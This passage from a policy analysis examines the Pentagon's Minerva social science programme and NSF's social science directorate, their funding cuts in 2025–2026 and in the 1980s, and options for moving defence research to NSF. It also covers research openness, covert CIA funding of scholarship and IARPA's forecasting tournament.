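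Evans also suggested that the closure might breach Congress's authorisation. This argument would be strong for any sum that Congress had named for Minerva in the text of a law, but it is weaker for any other funding, for the reason COSSA gave in 2020. Evans asked Congress to protect the programme from executive cuts, which suggests that the 2020 rescue had brought no lasting protection.

The Pentagon abolished the studies, and the $30 million it saved did not go to a civilian agency. Officials said they would concentrate resources on technology, and they offered neither the studies nor the money to NSF. Scholars who then turned to NSF found its social science budget shrinking too. It fell from $299 million in fiscal 2024 to $222 million in fiscal 2025, a cut more than twice the size of the Pentagon's saving.

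### What happened to NSF's social science in 1981

NSF's social scientists had faced the threat of cuts before. Roberta Balstad Miller recounts that within weeks of Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, his advisers had singled out social science for large cuts. The White House budget office proposed cutting NSF's funding for it by three-quarters.

Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* (2016) records that this proposal failed in the House, but NSF still lost social science funding. In *Social science at the NSF* (2026), the innovation economist Matt Clancy found that NSF had $33 million for social science when Congress passed a rescission, a law that takes back money already appropriated. The rescission removed $10 million, of which Congress later restored $1 million. The next year the administration asked to cut another $14 million from the remaining $24 million, and Congress agreed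 to $6.4 million.

That left $17.6 million, a fall of 47 per cent in two years. Both accounts can be right, because Congress refused the cut Reagan wanted and made a smaller but still severe one. Adjusted for inflation, the social sciences did not regain their 1980 funding until 1996.

Congress also had doubts about NSF's social science. Senator William Proxmire began mocking research grants in 1975, when he gave his first "Golden Fleece" award to an NSF study of why people fall in love. In 1979 the House passed a bill to reduce NSF's social science. In 1981 a Senate subcommittee wrote that the core of NSF's work was mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering, and that social science should grow only on "compelling evidence", according to Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* (2014).

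If Congress had moved the Pentagon's social science to NSF in the 1970s, these cuts would have hit the programme too. It would probably have shrunk by half and then recovered slowly. That would have been a bad outcome, but in 2025 Minerva had no prospect of even a slow recovery, because nothing was left to rebuild from.

### The directorate in 2025 and 2026

This time Congress opposed the cuts. For fiscal 2026 President Trump proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 per cent, leaving about $94 million for social science. A Senate committee said the social science directorate should get at least what it had received in 2024, as AERA's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals* reports. In the final agreement of January 2026, Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of only 3.4 per cent, and told the agency not to cut any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level.

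A 5 per cent cut would have reduced NSF's social science funding from $299 million in 2024 to about $284 million. In April the White House expected NSF to spend $154 million, a fall of 48 per cent in two years and almost exactly the proportion lost after 1981.

Joel Widder, a long-time advocate for NSF, found that its research account was the same in 2024 and 2026, at $7,176.5 million (Widder, 2026, in *IMHO*). Within it, the directorate for technology and partnerships gained $283 million, while the six older research directorates together lost $860 million. Social science lost the largest share, 40 per cent based on the figures in NSF's current plan, followed by biology at 27 per cent. Most of the money that did not go to the technology directorate went to cross-disciplinary programmes, running costs and polar research.

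The technology directorate is a useful precedent for giving NSF a new duty. Congress created it in law in 2022 and authorised $81 billion for the whole agency over five years. The authorisation for fiscal 2026 was $17.8 billion, about twice what Congress then appropriated. NSF still had to run the new directorate, and paid for it partly with money from the older ones. A law that gave NSF the Pentagon's social science without a matching appropriation would also take money from the existing directorates, though on a smaller scale.

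NSF went further in April and announced that it would close the directorate. By then awards had almost stopped. The count had reached only seven by 28 May, although, as Riddle noted, nobody had formally taken the money away. An agency can cut off a programme's funding by not making grants, and researchers may wait months before they can prove it.

The administration argues that federal research is spread too thinly. Finkelstein, in *FY27 Science Budget*, summarises a White House memorandum of September 2025 that called earlier spending "unfocused" and blamed "woke ideology" for some of it. Its five priorities included AI, energy and defence technology. NSF said that continuing grants in behavioural and cognitive science could fit these priorities. According to Higher Ed Dive, a White House spokesman told The Atlantic that innovation came from the hard sciences and not from "ideologically-driven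 'social sciences'".

A president is entitled to set priorities, and some social science grants may well have been poor. But the spokesman condemned whole disciplines, including economics and psychology, without saying which research had failed. His statement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's needs, because hypersonic missiles cannot replace conflict forecasts, which have to be right about politics and food prices.

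### Can the courts protect the money?

The researchers who sued NSF in November 2026 argue that it closed the directorate without giving reasons or consulting the National Science Board, which oversees the agency. The president had dismissed the whole board that April. The researchers also argue that NSF cannot meet its legal duty to support the social sciences if it shuts the office that does so.

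NSF has a legal duty to support social science, which Congress wrote into its charter in 1968. But no statute established the agency's social science directorate, as Widder (2026) points out in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*. If sued, NSF could argue that a few behavioural grants in other directorates satisfy the law, and the court would have to decide how much social science is enough.

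Individual grants have somewhat better protection. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal over cancelled grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. That left in place an order reinstating NSF and National Endowment for the Humanities grants with about $59 million still unpaid. The appeals court had found that the government probably violated the First Amendment by ending particular grants over the views they seemed to express.

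The same court distinguished this from the government's power to choose which programmes to fund. Its reasoning may therefore help a researcher if officials singled out their grant for its opinions, but help much less if the entire programme closed. The Pentagon ended all its social science at once, a crude step that may have been easier to defend in court than cancelling selected projects.

### What Congress has done since April

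The House and Senate have responded differently to the plan to abolish the directorate. House appropriators approved $7.0 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, a 20 per cent cut, and their bill does not mention the directorate, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). If that bill became law, NSF could go ahead with the closure.

The Republican leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee published their draft on 12 November, after what McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, calls a long delay. They proposed about $8.83 billion for NSF. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the accompanying text rejects closing the directorate and notes that NSF disobeyed the earlier limit on cuts to directorates. The text would also require NSF to publish its calls for proposals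 on time. But the defence of the directorate is in report language, the same kind of instruction that NSF had just ignored.

None of the twelve appropriations bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by 17 November. A stopgap was funding the government until 11 December, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *Issue 22 (November 17)* (2026), COSSA expects that several of the bills, if not all, will wait for the new majority, which could rewrite them. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, told reporters in November that he had heard nobody talk about finishing the bills at that stage. On 2 December negotiators were discussing another stopgap that would last into late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*.

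A stopgap funding bill keeps NSF's total budget near its present level but doesn't by itself reserve any of it for social science. NSF plans to close its social science directorate during the fiscal year that began on 1 October. Half of that year will be over by late March, and most of the directorate's staff already have other jobs. Congress may end up preserving the directorate's budget when no staff remain to review proposals.

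The delay matters for anyone hoping to move defence research now. Widder notes that the 2027 request would reduce the share of proposals NSF funds from 19 per cent to 7 per cent. For the political scientist in the earlier example, who lost her Navy grant, the expected value of applying to NSF would fall from about $104,000 at the 2025 success rate to about $40,000 at 7 per cent. She would first have to find a part of NSF willing to consider a study of civil conflict.

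### Which budget was safer?

Until 2025, NSF was the more reliable funder. Its social science shrank by almost half in the early 1980s but survived, whereas the Pentagon's Minerva programme faced closure twice in 17 years and the second attempt ended it. The Pentagon's wealth did little to protect Minerva, because the people who controlled the money did not need to spend it on social science and could drop the programme without asking Congress.

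Since then, the same administration has turned against social science at both agencies, within about a year, so scholars who had split their applications between the two lost out at both. This weakens one argument for leaving some research at the Pentagon, that having two sponsors protects scholars if either one withdraws. That protection works only when the threat comes from inside one agency, as it did in 2020, because a White House that dislikes a subject can act against it at every agency that funds it.

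Congress has been the more reliable supporter of both programmes in recent years, although it was not in 1981. Its support got the Pentagon to back down in 2020, but NSF did not back down in 2026.

### What a transfer law would need

A law to move defence social science to NSF would first have to deal with the two ceilings. Congress could start most easily by using the defence act to order the transfer of a stated sum to NSF, which needs no room under the ceiling for NSF's bill. In the second or third year, it could raise that ceiling and appropriate the money directly in NSF's bill. If it never took that second step, the programme would still depend on the defence subcommittee every year.

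The text of the act should specify the amount and restrict it to this research. The $2 million topics of 2019 and 2020 suggest that even a hostile department will spend earmarked money as directed. A separate line in NSF's budget had protected the materials laboratories in a similar way. The 5 per cent limit of 2026 shows that an instruction outside the act may achieve little.

Permanent law should also name the programme and the office that runs it. NSF's technology directorate has a legal charter of this kind and has grown, while the social science directorate has none and is closing. A charter does not guarantee a level of funding, though, and the 2027 budget request would cut the technology directorate's funding by 43 per cent.

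Congress would also have to keep NSF from leaving the money unspent. Without deadlines, officials could comply with the law on the amount and still make only seven awards. The law could set dates for publishing a call and making awards, and require GAO to report any shortfall.

A separate clause should move each existing grant to NSF with its unspent balance and original terms, so that researchers do not have to apply again. For the political scientist with a Navy grant, that clause is worth $1 million. Programme managers should be able to move as well, since NSF has been losing the staff who would otherwise manage the grants.

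A later Congress could still repeal the law or rescind the money by a simple majority, as it did in 1981. But opponents of the research would have to win a vote, which the Pentagon did not need to do in 2025.

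## Does a civilian funder ask different questions and reach the same users?

Moving the Pentagon's social science funding to NSF could change the research even if no money were lost, because the two agencies choose topics differently and deal with different officials. Advocates of civilian funding expect it to attract better scholars and give them more freedom to choose their questions. Defenders of Pentagon funding answer that it supports subjects other funders neglect, and that military officials need the results. Most of the evidence comes from the Minerva Research Initiative, and much of it from people who ran the programme or received its funding.

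### Scholars who refuse Pentagon money

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued in 2008 that military sponsorship would damage research even if the Pentagon never interfered with it. In SSRC's *Unveiling Minerva*, he asks readers to imagine an epidemiologist who wants to know whether smoking bans in bars have reduced lung disease. The National Institutes of Health would pay for such a study, but they fund only the best proposals. The tobacco industry has plenty of money and promises to leave researchers alone. Some scientists would refuse the industry's money on principle. Others would worry that colleagues would discount their results or that the stigma would hurt their chances of getting a government grant later. Most of the remaining applicants would be people who could not get money elsewhere or who already sympathised with the industry.

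Gusterson expected the same to happen with Minerva, especially in anthropology, where researchers depend on the trust of people abroad. The American Anthropological Association (2008) quoted his warning that this "selection bias" could lead to "dangerous analytical errors". Another essay for the Social Science Research Council predicted that anthropology's "lesser talents" would apply for funding.

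If Gusterson is right, the research will be weaker and friendlier to the military. Strict reviewers can guard against the first problem by rejecting poor proposals, but they can do little about the second because they cannot choose a critical study that nobody has proposed. SSRC's *The Minerva Controversy; a Cautionary Tale* remarks that critics tended to describe defence money as a disease, but Gusterson's argument holds even if the money changes nobody's mind.

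His comparison with tobacco is weaker than the rest. A tobacco company profits from one particular answer, whereas a defence ministry may lose soldiers if it receives a wrong forecast of a civil war. The comparison fits better when a study concerns the military's own conduct, such as whether air strikes help insurgents recruit.

Gusterson wanted to take Minerva away from the Pentagon altogether and give its money to private research bodies and a differently run NSF competition. He dismissed the joint competition of 2008 as cosmetic because the Pentagon would pick some of the reviewers and winners would have to attend meetings with its officials. However, the published rules allowed the Pentagon only to suggest reviewers. No anthropologists led the NSF projects, which counts somewhat against his view, though he could answer that the call also carried the Pentagon's logo.

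### Who sets the topics

A military sponsor can also narrow research by choosing which subjects to fund. Each spring the Minerva Initiative asked policy makers and operational staff in defence and national security to suggest changes to its topics. From 2018 its calls also discussed how the topics fitted the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of priorities. The Department of Defense's *DOD Awards $20.8M in Grants for Projects to Support Research* describes a round in which officials chose 15 teams from about 180 applicants, looking for proposals that would both advance basic social science and fit the strategy.

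SSRC's *Minerva and Critical Public Engagement* argues that military planners choose the kinds of social science closest to what they already think. It predicted that computer modellers and teams of technical problem-solvers would keep receiving most of the support. The list of grant leaders gives this some backing. Of the 102 people who led Minerva grants up to 2017, 53 had doctorates in political science and 12 in mathematics or computer science. Another 12 had doctorates in sociology, anthropology, demography, criminology, geography or similar fields.

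But the topics were broad and fairly stable from year to year, and applicants could propose others. For example, the 2017 topic "Societal Resilience & Sociopolitical (In)stability" would cover most theories of why states collapse, and the National Academies note that it returned in 2018 with the words rearranged.

Minerva's stated purpose probably narrowed its research more than any single topic did. The programme existed to help the Pentagon understand the forces that shape "regions of the world of strategic importance to the U.S.", which directed researchers towards foreign societies and away from the American military. Other parts of the Pentagon's budget funded exceptions, such as the Army study that Evans lost in 2025, which examined how predictions about AI, from utopian to dystopian, influence defence policy.

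### Questions that other funders neglected

Mahnken, who helped design Minerva, said in 2008 that it was "not about supporting combat operations". According to *Military's Social Science Grants Raise Alarm*, a press report reposted by OB Rag (2008), he said Gates wanted to fill a void in funding for basic social science.

Researchers funded by Minerva tend to agree that the void existed. Among the grant leaders in the National Academies survey who also knew NSF's grants, 54 per cent were more satisfied with Minerva's selection of important topics than with NSF's, and 10 per cent were less satisfied. No other feature of the programme compared as favourably. The committee cautioned that some NSF calls set no topics, and that those that do are not aimed at security researchers. In the full sample, 76 per cent said that Minerva had greatly increased their opportunities to take security research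 in new directions.

These answers show that Minerva suited the people who won its grants. A scholar who wanted to study something else would probably not have applied, and so would not appear in the survey. Other funders also supported some research on the subject. The National Academies report that 41 per cent of grant leaders later found money outside the Pentagon to build on their Minerva work, and NSF was one of the most common sources.

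Brandon Valeriano, who held a chair at the Marine Corps University, disliked some of the ways Minerva judged proposals. But he told Inside Higher Ed in 2020 that the programme should be improved rather than cut, because many strong scholars could contribute to national defence.

### How good was the research?

In 2017 the Pentagon asked the National Academies to review Minerva's first decade. According to the National Academies' *Overview of the Committee's Information-Gathering Activities*, the reviewers held 14 telephone interviews with current and former Pentagon staff, surveyed grant leaders and university research administrators, attended Minerva's 2018 conference, and heard from outside experts. Of the 102 grant leaders, 76 completed the survey, and 67 of those 76 reported what their grants had produced.

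The committee had to rely on these lists because the Pentagon had no central record of the grants and officials could not supply a definitive list of projects. The committee obtained an annual or final report for only about half of the projects.

The National Academies counted 1,204 publications and presentations from 57 grant leaders, including 152 articles in peer-reviewed journals. The median grant leader reported two peer-reviewed articles, and 18 reported none, partly because some grants had only just begun.

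To judge quality, the committee first checked journal rankings, which it found for 138 articles. Of these, 46 per cent had appeared in journals that ranked in the top tenth of their field by citations and in the top quarter on a second measure that gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. The committee then checked each article's field-weighted citation impact, which divides the article's citations by the number expected for its field over three years, so an average article scores 1.0. The median for 125 Minerva articles was 1.9, and about two-thirds scored above 1.0.

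These results make it unlikely that Minerva attracted only weak scholars, but they do not show that it did as well as a civilian funder would have done with the same money. Most grants went to leading research universities, whose staff would probably beat the world average whoever paid them. The committee considered comparing grantees with other social scientists but decided that it could not do so rigorously, so the National Academies drew no conclusion about what Minerva had caused.

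The committee could have made a rough comparison between the Minerva grants chosen by NSF and the rest. NSF had chosen 18 grants, and about 14 of their leaders supplied lists of results. But the committee broke down its publication figures only by year and field, not by selecting agency. The comparison would have proved little, because the grants were few and varied so much in size, but it would have been the closest thing to a direct test.

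The results were weaker in anthropology, Gusterson's own discipline. Minerva researchers reported only four articles in anthropology and cultural studies journals, none of them in the top tenth. They reported 53 in political science and international relations, and 55 per cent of those were in the top tenth. Four articles are too few to judge quality. The low number is consistent with Gusterson's prediction that anthropologists would stay away, but it could also mean that the programme offered them little to study.

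Only 12 per cent of grant leaders surveyed by the National Academies mentioned criticism from colleagues over taking Pentagon money, and the Academies concluded that such concerns were "not pervasive". But the survey covered only people who had accepted the money, while Gusterson's argument is about those who refuse it. Some Pentagon staff suspected that younger scholars were more cautious about defence funding because it might harm their careers.

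A defence body may also end up with weaker research because it favours policy relevance when choosing projects. In interviews, some Pentagon staff said that relevance had tipped the decision for certain projects, and some thought this was the main reason those projects fell short scientifically. Staff also said they routinely turned down strong proposals, so if that explanation is right, the Pentagon sometimes chose poorly from a good set of applicants.

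### Policy staff against research offices

Pentagon officials wanted different things from Minerva. Policy staff usually needed answers quickly and were used to deciding with whatever information they had. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices wanted scholars to investigate questions thoroughly. In the 2018 round, the Pentagon published its call in May and announced the awards the following January. The research then took several years, so an official who suggested a topic might well have changed jobs before the results arrived.

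After the research offices gained more say in 2017, their programme managers were happier, but the National Academies warned that the projects the offices preferred might seem less useful to policy staff. Two of the 2018 topics, economic interdependence and how allies share the burden of defence, were broader than the interests of any of the three services' research offices.

Moving the programme to NSF would take both groups out of the decision. It would not make research faster, and NSF's academic reviewers would probably favour thoroughness even more than the military research offices did.

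### Security demands at NSF

A civilian agency can also face security demands. In 2013 Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma added a clause to a spending bill that required NSF's director to certify that each political science project it funded promoted "national security or the economic interests of the United States". NSF responded by suspending its political science programme for the autumn round and restored the funding in the next fiscal year, according to Moustafa's *Political Science at the NSF*.

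Coburn's test resembled the Mansfield Amendment but applied to a civilian agency. It would have done little harm to research that NSF had inherited from the Pentagon, because a forecast of civil war, for example, plainly serves national security. A study of why Americans vote might not have passed.

In September 2019 NSF changed its political science funding again, this time without a new law, by replacing the Political Science Program with two others. The Security and Preparedness Program covers subjects including international relations, political violence, changes of regime and political economy. The Accountable Institutions and Behavior Program covers elections, public attitudes and public policy. Anthropology, economics, psychology and sociology kept programmes under their own names. NSF officials assured political scientists that the agency would fund the same research as before, and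 said that presenting it under new names would make it less of a target for hostile members of Congress. Some leaders of the American Political Science Association feared that scholars would now have to present ordinary political questions as security problems.

Moustafa, a political scientist, tested these assurances in March 2021. He invited 189 scholars who had won standard grants in the old programme's last ten years to fill in an anonymous survey. The 53 per cent who responded read the new descriptions and imagined applying again for a project that NSF had already funded.

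| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Would apply to Accountable Institutions and Behavior | 62.4% |
| Would apply to Security and Preparedness | 24.7% |
| Would not apply to either | 12.9% |
| *Of those who would apply:* | |
| Would change nothing | 51.1% |
| Would change only the framing | 35.2% |
| Would change both framing and substance | 13.7% |

About 101 people replied, so by these shares roughly 25 would have stayed away or changed the research itself, and another 31 would have described the same research differently. When asked about the field as a whole, three-quarters expected the new programmes to change what NSF funded.

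The survey measures expectations, and Moustafa did not check them against the grants that NSF later made. Nearly half of those invited did not answer, and scholars who disliked the change may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents chose the programme without "security" in its name, so the security label cannot explain all the rewriting. Even so, about a quarter of respondents thought their projects, which NSF had already judged worth funding, would no longer fit.

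The Pentagon's purposes may put scholars off, but NSF's old programme had a selection bias too. According to Moustafa, it mainly funded projects that gathered large datasets. Political theorists and scholars who relied on interviews or interpretation had learned to look for funding elsewhere.

The new names protected the field only briefly. In April 2026, after NSF announced it would close its social science directorate, the American Political Science Association condemned the plan in its *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026).

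### A school course that angered Congress

NSF has also come under pressure over moral values, which have little to do with security. It had funded the development of "Man: A Course of Study", a course in human behaviour for fifth-grade pupils (about ten years old). By 1975 more than 1,700 elementary schools in 47 states offered it. Representative John Conlan of Arizona charged that the course distorted basic family values. His campaign led to an attempt in the House to make Congress approve every NSF project before the agency could fund it.

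The proposal failed, as Mazuzan records in his official history. It would also have covered physics and chemistry grants, so a dispute about a school course threatened the independence of the whole agency. Deitchman had worried about the same kind of spillover at the Pentagon. However, the course was teaching material, and a research article on family life would have reached far fewer parents.

Similar complaints have returned. Riddle reports that Senator Ted Cruz described many programmes funded by NSF's social science directorate as "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". In April 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, and at the start of May it cancelled 344 more that it said did not match its priorities. Some of the first grants cancelled concerned misinformation, according to NPR's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation* (2025). The Pentagon had also funded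 misinformation research, as Social Science Space's *Latest Defense Department Minerva Grants Look at AI, Misinformation, Climate* (2023) shows. It ended its whole social science portfolio a month before the first NSF cancellations, so a scholar of propaganda could have lost a grant from either agency that spring.

### How results reach officials

Defenders of Pentagon funding say it puts researchers close to the people who need their work. Minerva researchers briefed Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, as well as Special Operations Command, the National Security Agency and the president's national security adviser. Some lectured in a series organised with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Pentagon managers told a National Academies committee that the briefings had influenced policy, but its account gives no example of a decision that changed.

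The committee asked grant leaders whether Minerva had increased their opportunities to meet different kinds of official. Some said the question did not apply or gave no answer.

| Officials | Greatly increased | Somewhat increased | Did not increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, Navy or Air Force staff | 26% | 42% | 28% |
| Other Pentagon staff | 26% | 38% | 30% |
| National security staff in other agencies | 22% | 37% | 34% |
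| Members of Congress and their staff | 13% | 29% | 50% |

Most Minerva researchers gained some access to the military, but nearly three in ten gained none, though the military was paying them. The National Academies called the knowledge the researchers had produced "highly underutilized". Many people in the Pentagon did not know what Minerva did. An official who wanted an expert on a particular country had to ask around, because there was no searchable list of projects. For part of the period the programme had only an interim director, who could give it a fifth of her time. Only two projects later received applied research (6.2) money. Minerva's office asked for its own applied budget in 2018 but did not get enough support.

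The committee recommended a permanent full-time director, a public database of projects and a proper plan for telling officials about results. These are cheap measures for a programme that cost about $20 million a year. Their absence suggests that Minerva's place in the Pentagon gave it access to possible users, but that few of them were looking for its findings.

Military colleges offered a slower route to users, because an officer who learned about research on insurgency in class might use it years later when planning an operation. Minerva's first scheme for teachers at these colleges closed because many of the proposals were disappointing. Its successor, the Defense Education and Civilian University Research partnership (DECUR), paired a researcher at a military college with one at a civilian university. Minerva also paid for fellowships with the US Institute of Peace, which in one round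 gave 12 awards to doctoral students from more than 220 applications.

Evans, a former grantee, says the Pentagon improved matters after 2020. Minerva held its annual review close to the Pentagon, and people in uniform attended. Its researchers joined working groups on subjects such as violent extremism and autonomous weapons. The published evaluation stops before most of these changes, so it does not show how well they worked.

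NSF has no comparable network of military users. Its researchers publish their results, report to the agency and mostly have to find interested officials themselves. Government officials still seem to find the work. Social Science Space's *NSF's Embattled SBE Directorate Shown as Agency's Policy Heavyweight* (2026) reports that the social science directorate has the smallest budget of NSF's eight discipline-based directorates, but that US government policy documents cite its research more than any other directorate's. A citation shows that someone who worked on the document knew of the research, but not that the research affected a decision. The count also covers policy of every kind, so it is weak evidence of whether military planners read NSF's research on war.

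The civilian route works well when the results can be public and another agency needs them. Lori Peek, a sociologist whose field NSF has supported, worked in 2019 on an earthquake warning system for the United States. She told Riddle that predicting the earthquakes was easier than getting people to sign up for alerts and understand what to do. But a military command planning an evacuation abroad may not be able to tell an outside researcher what it needs to know. A Pentagon programme manager is better placed to find out and pass on a version that is safe to share.

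Many of Minerva's other links to users do not depend on who pays. Pirtle (2026) argues that choices about how to fund and organise social science can matter a good deal. NSF could copy much of what worked. It could hold a yearly conference near the Pentagon, publish a searchable database and set aside travel money for briefings. Teams with NSF grants could include teachers from military colleges. NSF would find it harder to get commands to suggest good topics every spring, because the commands would have less influence over which topics it funded.

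Nobody yet knows how much access to officials researchers would lose in such a move. The National Academies survey included the 18 researchers whose Minerva grants NSF had managed, and 16 of them responded, but the published results do not separate their answers about meeting officials from other researchers' answers. The committee did not survey the officers and analysts who were supposed to use the research, so its figures on access come only from the researchers.

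## Does leaving a defence body make research more open?

Project Camelot was unclassified, and so was the research that Minerva funded, but critics of Pentagon social science often object to its secrecy. Classification is only one of four things that "secrecy" can mean.

The government can classify research results, so that only people with a security clearance may read them. It can also label them controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which researchers may not freely release. A sponsor can hide from readers and interviewees that it paid for the research. And researchers can publish an article but keep its data closed, perhaps because the data are on loan from a military unit or would identify the people interviewed.

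Neither the Navy nor NSF normally classifies or controls the results of basic research grants to universities, so moving such a grant from the Navy to NSF changes little in that respect. Applied work is different because Pentagon contracts often require the department's approval before a researcher publishes. The move also lets the researcher name a civilian sponsor, but this makes the work more open only if someone had been concealing the defence sponsor.

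Access to data can improve or get worse when research leaves a defence body. NSF cannot make the Navy release its patrol reports. But in draft grant rules of 2026, NSF proposed that researchers put accepted manuscripts and datasets in its public archive by the time an article is published, ending the 12-month delay NSF had allowed. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* (2026) reports that the same draft seemed to bar researchers from using grants to pay publication fees, which can run to thousands of dollars. McKenzie's *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026) reports that NSF has since dropped some of its most controversial proposals.

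### The rule of 1985 and the pledge of 2008

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American technology. In 1982 the Pentagon and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. It found that the Soviets had obtained a significant amount of technology, but that little of it had come through universities or open publication.

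President Reagan's administration used that finding as the basis for NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scholars ordinarily publish. Before making an award, an agency must decide whether to classify the work, and it must review its grants periodically after that. If it does not classify the research, it may not restrict how scholars conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

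The directive therefore left agencies little room for a category between secret and open. It also applied to every federal agency, so a professor who moved from the Navy to NSF stayed under the same rule. It does not mention social science and was plainly written with technology in mind.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, because Congress can pass a new statute at any time.

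Gates went further when he announced Minerva in 2008. In a passage quoted by the National Academies, he promised "complete openness" and said there would be "no room for 'sensitive but unclassified'" restrictions. "Sensitive but unclassified" was then a common name for what the government now calls controlled unclassified information. He also invited views critical of the Pentagon.

The Pentagon seems to have kept this promise, although it was made in a speech and a later secretary could have dropped it. In 2020 the National Academies described the programme as still unclassified, open to researchers of any nationality and able to pay universities abroad.

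Gates also wanted to make some data easier to get. The Chinese government publishes a great deal about its armed forces, but often only inside China. In *Secretary of Defense Robert M. Gates, Speech to Association of American Universities* (2008), Gates proposed a shared archive of documents that researchers had collected, with a common catalogue and loans between libraries. Staff at the Naval War College had already started a smaller archive on the Chinese navy.

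### Covert CIA money

The worst cases of hidden sponsorship in American scholarship involved the CIA. A U.S. Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated them in 1975 and 1976, with access to most of the agency's files on the period before 1967.

The CIA passed much of its money through foundations, some real and some invented for the purpose. The Church Committee looked at 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations had made between 1963 and 1966, leaving out the three largest foundations (Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie). At least 108 of the grants, or 15 per cent, included CIA money. Nearly half of the grants for international activities included it, as did more than a third of those for the physical, life and social sciences.

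Later writers sometimes claim more than these figures show. The anthropologist David Price, in CounterPunch, writes that the CIA secretly funded or influenced about half the grants for international research in the 1960s. The committee's "nearly half" covered only four years and applied to all international activities, including student groups and trade unions as well as research.

Some of the money paid for social science. In 1951 the CIA helped to set up a research institute at a major American university to study political, economic and social change around the world, and it covertly funded the institute for more than ten years. The State Department, a civilian agency without much research money of its own, proposed the institute, and its under secretary asked the CIA to pay for it.

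The CIA also produced or subsidised well over a thousand books before the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. Many authors did not know the agency was involved. The committee worried that specialists on foreign regions might be relying on such books as evidence, especially about China, which few Americans could visit in the 1960s. A CIA writer reviewed one of the agency's books in the New York Times.

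The system began to collapse in February 1967, when the magazine Ramparts revealed that the CIA had funded the National Student Association since 1952. Only two of the association's officers were supposed to know about the funding, and they signed secrecy agreements. President Johnson asked a committee led by Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, to respond. Katzenbach recommended that no federal agency give covert support to American educational or voluntary organisations, and Johnson accepted this as policy.

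President Johnson's 1967 policy against covert funding of educational and private voluntary organisations applied to the Pentagon as well as the CIA, but he never made it an executive order and Congress never made it law. Before the deadline at the end of 1967, the CIA gave some organisations advance funding, in some cases enough for two more years. It also decided that the policy protected institutions but not individuals. In 1976 it was still using several hundred academics at more than 100 American colleges, universities and institutes, mostly to provide leads and make introductions. At most of these places, nobody else on campus knew about their work for the CIA.

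A civilian grant did not rule out a connection with the CIA. The agency's own rules barred it from using Fulbright scholars in its operations, but not people on the government's other exchange programmes. The Church Committee wanted Congress to extend the ban to everyone on those programmes.

### Why hidden sponsors did more damage than classification

Classifying a study keeps outsiders from reading it but does not require anyone to lie to its subjects, whereas hiding the sponsor deceives them. The Chileans who talked to Hugo Nutini in 1965 could not judge the risk of helping him because he had told them that NSF was funding the work.

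Secret funding also harms honest scholars. In a 1966 study, the CIA concluded that real foundations were its best cover, because they reassured an organisation's members and critics that its income was private and respectable. Once the public learned this, a grant from a respectable foundation was no longer good evidence that a scholar's funding was private. According to a declassified CIA history released by the National Archives, Dean Rusk suggested early in the Kennedy administration that the agency could fund some of its covert projects openly, and remarked that foundations were sometimes embarrassed.

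Nobody measured how far trust fell abroad, so this judgement rests on particular scandals, but they support the same conclusion. Project Camelot collapsed although the Army had not classified it, and the anthropologists' 1967 statement condemned clandestine work. The Church Committee saw no harm in scholars openly advising intelligence agencies, but thought using academics covertly would damage those open contacts.

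Civilian supervision can also make research more secret, as it did when the State Department's review council required higher classifications after Camelot.

### An intelligence agency that published its research

In 2011 the US intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), began a public forecasting tournament. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, more than 200 in the first two years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives examples such as the price of oil, clashes at sea between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study.

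The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments inside the tournament. It began with 2,246 volunteers and assigned them at random to different conditions (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some took a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them habits such as asking how often similar events had happened before. Some worked alone, some saw what other forecasters thought, some worked in teams of up to 25, and others traded in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. In the second year the project put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2 per cent, into five teams and called them superforecasters.

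The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

The table gives average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower is better.

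| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

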